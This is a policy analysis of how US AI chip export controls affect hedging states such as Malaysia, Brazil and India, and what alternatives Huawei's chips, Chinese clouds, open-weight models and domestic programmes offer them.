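This is a good answer when Washington only withholds its own chips. It is a weaker defense of the November rule's threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, because WTO members have promised one another access to their markets. It also doesn't justify American control over resales that involve no American company.

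The November terms also stop short of requiring a general choice against China. A data centre in Johor may still rent Chinese companies ordinary servers or a small number of AI chips. Washington itself allows some chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount its maker sells for use in the United States. These sales make it harder for a Malaysian minister to explain why a company in Johor should turn away the same Chinese customer.

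Broader terms would put more pressure on states to choose sides. For example, the alignment clause in Malaysia's unratified trade agreement might have let Washington extend the limits to other trade with China. The objection is strong against such a clause, but it applies to the November rule mainly as a question of how far the limits go.

### Licences that Washington can withdraw

In Brazil, Queiroz notes that the licence system lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, and that it may affect the supercomputer the federal government plans to buy. The objection is that a government should not let important services depend on permission that another government can withdraw, and so Brazil should not build its services on American chips, which need a licence.

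But Washington could also cut off supply that came without conditions, so licensing did not create the dependence. According to Morrison Foerster's dates, most companies in the five listed countries had three days' notice before they lost licence-free access in November 2026.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't address the government's larger worry about relying on one foreign supplier, whatever the terms. Teter's account of the suspended affiliates rule adds to that worry, since Washington might tighten or relax controls as part of a bargain with Beijing in which Brazil has no say.

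A cut-off would not shut down the supercomputer, because chips already in place would continue to work. What the laboratory would lose is replacements, expansion and perhaps technical support. If it had 1,000 chips and 5 percent of those remaining failed each year (an invented rate), it would still have about 857 after three years:

1,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 857

Chips that needed regular electronic authorisation to keep running would be much riskier than chips that needed only a licence to buy. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in the authorisation mechanism to restrict another's chips. A government worried about essential services should therefore resist remote shut-off more firmly than it resists purchase licences.

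Conditions could even make a buyer's supply more secure if they bound both sides. For example, Washington could promise a year's notice before changing the terms, as long as the buyer passed its checks. That buyer would be more secure than one that needed no licence but could lose access in three days.

### One screening rule with three authors

Some of these objections concern what a condition requires, and others concern who writes it and who checks compliance. For example, a rule might require a data centre to identify the owners of any customer renting more than 12 million TPP, and refuse those with headquarters in China. The data centre would turn away the same tenants whether Washington imposed the rule through its export controls, members of a coalition wrote it together and appointed joint inspectors, or Malaysia's parliament passed it and Malaysian officials checked compliance.

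| Objection | Imposed by Washington | Written jointly by members | Adopted under national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| American law governs local business | Applies | Answered for members that agreed | Answered |
| Countries in tiers | Applies | Answered among members if American firms follow the same rule | Applies if Washington keeps its list |
| Reports to a foreign government | Applies | Reduced, because joint inspectors hold the data | Answered if the data stay in Malaysia |
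| A choice against China | Applies | Applies | Applies, but as Malaysia's own decision |
| Withdrawal of supply | Applies | Applies unless Washington gives up the power to act alone | Applies |

Writing the screening rule jointly would help most with the objections about foreign law, unequal treatment and reporting. It would not help a government that is mainly worried about losing Chinese tenants. For that, the members would have to change what the rule says, for instance by letting Chinese companies rent chips for approved uses under supervision. A government that fears being cut off would need a promise from the supplier, whoever writes the rule.

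Some evidence suggests that who writes export controls affects whether states accept them. Multilateral groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot bind anyone, yet Voetelink notes that states outside them regularly adopt their control lists. Singapore adopts these lists but declines to enforce unilateral foreign controls. The comparison is imperfect because the multilateral lists and the American chip rules also cover different goods.

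Anwar wants Southeast Asian governments to take a common position, but that would still be only a demand to Washington. Jointly written terms would need American agreement, and Washington would have to accept slower decisions and sometimes lose an argument. It has less reason to accept this while it can impose terms alone.

Joint inspection may be easier to obtain than joint drafting of the rules. Tran argues that when outsiders cannot see inside AI systems, authority moves to whoever controls certification and auditing. The same could happen with data centres. If Washington set the threshold but accepted the findings of Singaporean inspectors, Singapore would gain real influence over how the rule worked. The arrangement would fail if American officials could ignore any finding they disliked.

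National adoption can also be less independent than it looks. A parliament that copies an American rule under threat of tariffs formally enacts it but has little choice. Better signs of independence would be that the parliament changed the draft, that a local court can review decisions, and that the country can repeal the law without an automatic penalty.

### Bargaining positions and fixed limits

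Governments have good reason to present a negotiable demand as a matter of sovereignty, because a government that seems unable to give way may get a better offer. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would "not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold", meaning limits on what American firms export from Malaysia. In the same answer, he said this was where the talks currently stood. Five days later, The Straits Times quoted him as saying "we are still negotiating". His statements are consistent with either a firm limit or a bargaining position.

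How a government responds when the terms change would be better evidence of why it objects. If it accepts the same rule once Washington offers more chips or a lower tariff, its objection was a bargaining position. If it accepts once local inspectors replace American ones, with no other improvement, it probably cared about who did the checking. If the objection is a fixed limit, we would expect the government to maintain it after either change and apply it to similar Chinese demands.

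Each refusal of a generous offer makes a fixed limit more likely. Suppose American officials initially put its probability at 0.5, and think a government that is only bargaining would refuse such an offer 30 percent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After one refusal, the probability rises to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

After a second, it is about 0.92. That is too high if the government is holding out because it expects an even better third offer.

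Malaysia's record suggests that it is willing to bargain over its objection to enforcing foreign controls, since it signed the alignment clause, though without ratifying it, in return for a limit on tariffs. Its refusal to exclude Chinese investors has not had a comparable public test. India resisted American operators and surprise inspections for the Cray but accepted American security around the machine, so it apparently objected firmly to some forms of control and was willing to bargain over others.

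## Chinese offers and domestic computing as alternatives

A hedging state can realistically refuse American terms only if it has another source of computing power. In late 2026 the most direct substitute is Huawei's Ascend series of AI chips, which are good enough for many uses but scarce even in China. A state can also rent from Chinese cloud companies, run free Chinese models that need few chips, or subsidise computing at home.

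### How many chips China makes

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, most of them far more powerful. To compare the two, Epoch AI uses TPP to convert each company's output into the equivalent number of H100s. Huawei's comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 0.04

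Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's share is only 6 percent.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. That is half the TPP of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950.

Memory limits production more than anything else. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Export controls cut Huawei off from the latest South Korean and American versions, so it has relied on smuggled memory and on a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of its Ascend chips this year use slower memory.

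How much this matters depends on what the buyer will use the chips for. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips are level on memory speed per dollar. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, while running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each piece of text it produces.

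Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips and use more domestic chips to run the trained models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The difficulty of training on Huawei's chips matters less to most hedging states, which mainly want to run models.

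### What is left for export

Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although delivery may take longer than a year. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. It expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

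Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Baidu, add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for the same domestic memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of the high-bandwidth memory produced by China's largest memory maker will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

Nobody outside Huawei can say how many Ascend chips it has exported. In September 2026 its rotating chairman said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that he did not name the customers or break down the shipments. The Straits Times article reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, which suggests that sales there are at an early stage.

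Huawei could do more for a single small buyer than its share of world output suggests. A government that wanted the equivalent of 5,000 H100s for its universities would need about two days of Huawei's production, which Beijing could arrange as a political favour. A 100-megawatt commercial data centre holds about 80,000 H100s, assuming 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. Supplying the equivalent would take 9 percent of what Huawei will make this year, and Malaysia has 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity. China can therefore offer a hedging state a public AI system, but not yet the chips for a data-centre industry.

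### The Malaysian announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Chinese companies had probably developed or produced their AI chips, including certain Ascend models, in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids people from dealing in goods they know are connected with such a violation. A Malaysian company could therefore face US penalties for using such a chip bought from a Chinese seller.

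Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concluded that BIS guidance effectively banned both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing three Ascend models and comparable Chinese chips. BIS originally warned against using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". It removed those words during a dispute with Beijing, but still warned of enforcement.

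Six days after the guidance came out, the Malaysian company Skyvast launched an AI cloud in Kuala Lumpur. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said at the launch that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026, according to Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek would provide one of its models. Domino Theory's *Malaysia's Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project* quotes her as calling the launch "a national declaration".

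Developing Telecoms reported that the first cloud ran on only eight Ascend chips. Skyvast and its partners had set aside $60 million of the project's $160 million for the chips still to come, according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X the next day that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration was rescinding the Diffusion Rule just in time. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei that same day without giving a reason. On 21 May the trade ministry (MITI) said in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. The ministry promised to comply fully with applicable export-control laws and reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to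 set its own policies. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described the country as "fiercely independent".

Huawei then said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. If that is true, either Skyvast got its eight chips from someone else or the description of its system was wrong.

American pressure is the most likely reason Malaysia retreated so quickly. Malaysia was negotiating over tariffs and needed Nvidia's chips for a data-centre boom, so it had a lot to lose by offending Washington. But a junior minister may also have presented a private project as national policy without asking MITI, the ministry responsible for export controls. In that case MITI would have wanted a correction even without American pressure, though perhaps not within two days.

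Malaysia gave up very little. If the 3,000 Ascend chips drew as much power as H100s, they would have used less than 4 megawatts, or about 0.3 percent of the country's data-centre capacity. The government also did not tell Skyvast to stop, and Bloomberg's reporters could not establish whether the project would continue. The episode shows that Washington could make a government disown Huawei's chips, but not whether Malaysia would have banned a private company from buying them, because the government never had to make that decision.

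Sacks's reaction also suggests that a hedging state can gain leverage from even a weak alternative. He cited Huawei's arrival as a reason to sell more American chips abroad. Malaysia did not cause the end of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. But as long as American officials fear losing markets to Huawei, a government may get better terms by considering an offer it would be reluctant to accept.

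### Chinese clouds and open models

Between them, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run cloud data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. They can fully replace American companies for storage, websites and office software, often at a lower price. For AI, they face the same chip shortage as everyone else in China. BIS is unlikely to license advanced American chips for their data centres in any country. They could install Chinese chips instead, or let a customer in São Paulo use chips in China over the internet, but either would take computing power away from Chinese customers.

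Open-weight models reduce the need for chips more directly. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download them, run them and adapt them. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Compressed to 4 bits, they need

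671 × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 336 gigabytes

and fit with room to spare. A model with 30 billion weights compressed in the same way takes 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. A ministry could therefore run a capable model on one server, though a service for millions of people would need many more.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers open-weight models one of the main ways for countries without AI chips to build some capacity of their own. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and Stanford University's estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training has not become cheap in the same way, and being able to run someone else's model does not enable a country to build its own.

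Open models offer some protection against being cut off, because nobody can take back weights that a government has already downloaded. But they reduce dependence on American AI companies more than on American chips. A free model gives more people a reason to run AI, which requires chips, so open models could increase a country's demand for Nvidia's products even as they reduce the number of chips needed for each task.

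Gomes also argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smugglers, informal tools and providers outside Western rules. His evidence for the first two is good and includes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But smuggling shows that buyers still want American chips, and he gives no example of a government that moved to a Chinese supplier because of export controls.

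### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also offers its own coalition. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but no country had formally announced membership until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). In November, a ministry spokesperson said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China had ratified the agreement (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

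*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil among the first 29 countries to join the group. Vietnam's chargé d'affaires in Beijing signed for Vietnam on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| State | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
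|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Not among the members listed in July 2026 | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Not among the members listed in July 2026 | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Brazil | Not among the members listed in July 2026 | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Vietnam | Not among the members listed in July 2026 | Signed 31 July 2026 |
| Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Not among the signatories named in July 2026 |
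| India | Signed February 2026 | Not among the signatories named in July 2026 |

Kazakhstan appears on both of Starr's lists, so joining one group does not rule out joining the other, although the six states have divided exactly between the two. Airlangga Hartarto, who signed for Indonesia, said the Chinese body was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. He had been one of the ministers behind Indonesia's trade deal with Washington five months earlier.

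All four signed before the November 2026 rule, so it can't have pushed them into the Chinese group. Earlier controls may have had some influence, but so may China's importance as a trading partner and how little the four gave up by signing. The benefits Starr reports are 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres in several regions and wider access to a Chinese weather-warning system, and do not include chips. For now the organisation gives its members another diplomatic forum but does little to help them withstand a cut-off by Washington.

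### Chinese objections to American terms

Beijing can also raise the legal risk of complying with American rules. Lim (2025) reports in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that on 21 May 2025, as Malaysia was disowning the Skyvast project, China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for "any organization or individual" that carried out or helped carry out the American measures against Huawei's chips. Taken literally, the threat would cover a Malaysian company that cancelled an Ascend order because of the BIS guidance. The same company would risk American penalties if it went ahead with the order.

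In November 2025, China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had grave concerns about parts of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which included a promise to align with American export controls. The ministry asked Malaysia to handle the matter with its own long-term interests in mind. In April 2025, Beijing had warned all governments that it would retaliate against deals made at China's expense.

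China does not appear to have followed these warnings with a tariff, import ban or investment limit against Malaysia or Indonesia. Malaysia never ratified its agreement, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to punish a government for applying it. Retaliation would also hurt Chinese companies, which use about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity and can't easily find as many advanced chips at home. That gives Malaysia some protection, but Beijing will have less to lose by retaliating if the November rule forces Chinese tenants out.

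### India's subsidised computing

Of the six states, India has the largest public programme for AI computing. The government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (US$1.25 billion) over five years. The scheme had about 34,000 GPUs by the end of May 2025 and 38,000 by the end of that year. In February 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000.

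Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the rent for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The average price has been around ₹65 (75 US cents) an hour. The totals count chips that companies have committed to the scheme, so fewer may be running on any given day.

The programme makes computing power cheaper and keeps it in India, but it does not reduce dependence on American technology. The chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's. If all 38,000 matched the H100, they would represent about 15 hours of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Replacing them with Chinese chips of the same total power would take 16 days of Huawei's output:

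38,000 ÷ 880,000 × 365 ≈ 16

Huawei could probably spare that many chips over a year or two. India's distrust of Chinese suppliers, which has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, would be a greater obstacle than supply.

India has a separate programme for making chips, which began in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore (about US$10 billion). Its largest project is a factory that Tata is building in Gujarat with the Taiwanese manufacturer PSMC. It will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, which are suited to cars, appliances and power equipment. TSMC makes the H100 with a process in the 5-nanometre class, which fits many times more transistors into the same area.

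Vaishnaw said in early 2025 that India could have its own GPU within three to five years. This is plausible because India has plenty of chip designers, but no Indian factory could make a competitive GPU. TSMC or a similar company would have to make it, so the finished chip would fall under US export controls. It would also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from South Korean and American companies. China has spent far more than India and still hasn't solved either the manufacturing or the memory problem.

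The other states are further behind. Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, and Brazil's planned public supercomputer will probably use imported chips. These projects can give a country more skilled engineers and more control over who uses its computers, but they won't give it another source of advanced chips in the next few years.

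### Compliance now, diversification later

For now, weak alternatives encourage states to comply with the American terms. A company that loses access to Nvidia chips in 2027 can't expect Huawei to fill a large order, and no domestic factory can fill one either. Even a government that resents the terms has reason to meet them while it looks for something better.

Over a longer period, fear of a cut-off may strengthen the alternatives. China is the clearest example. After the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, China put more money into its own industry, and Huawei became a serious supplier. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure for this reason in 2025, although Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in sales and so had an interest in the argument. After four years of effort, Huawei's output is about 4 percent of Nvidia's. None of the six hedging states has China's money,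 engineers or home market, so their own efforts will probably produce less.

Hedging states may benefit from China's investment instead. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, roughly 14 to 20 times its output this year. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. But a hedging state only needs Huawei to have chips left to export, which will depend on how fast Chinese demand grows.

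Buying some Chinese chips as insurance would not be ruinously expensive even now. Suppose a government spends a tenth of its chip budget on the 950DT and the rest on Nvidia's B300. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the computing power it gets, compared with spending everything on Nvidia, is

0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.93

so the insurance costs it 7 percent of its computing power, along with the legal risk from the BIS guidance. A government that accepts this loss for work that depends on arithmetic is hedging by Lim and Cooper's stricter test, because it gives something up. If it buys the same chips for work that depends on memory speed, where the price gap disappears, it may simply be shopping around.

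The long-run effect will be hard to see at first. C-DAC took three years from its founding to deliver its first machine, and a modern chip factory takes longer, so spending prompted by the November rule may produce nothing usable before 2030. Buyers threatened with a cut-off may even buy more American chips at first. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. A rise in Nvidia's sales to Brazil or Malaysia next year could therefore reflect either trust in Washington or stockpiling by companies that fear losing access.

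To measure how the November rule affected spending on alternatives, researchers would need monthly figures for what governments and large operators actually spend on non-American chips, domestic design and factories, from before the rule until several years after it. Announced budgets aren't enough, because governments often spend much less than they announce. Huawei's shipments by country would show whether Chinese chips had begun to replace American ones. The spending figures would also have to cover countries not on the November list, because India was expanding its programmes without any new licence requirement. If spending on alternatives rose by 30 percent in the listed countries and by 20 percent in similar unlisted ones, the listing could explain only about 10 percentage points of the increase.

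Public tenders could give an earlier sign than purchases of Chinese chips. A government that fears losing its supplier can require software that runs on more than one company's chips, which costs little and makes a later switch much easier. If such clauses became common in the listed countries after November 2026 but stayed rare elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the rule had made governments prepare to leave their supplier.
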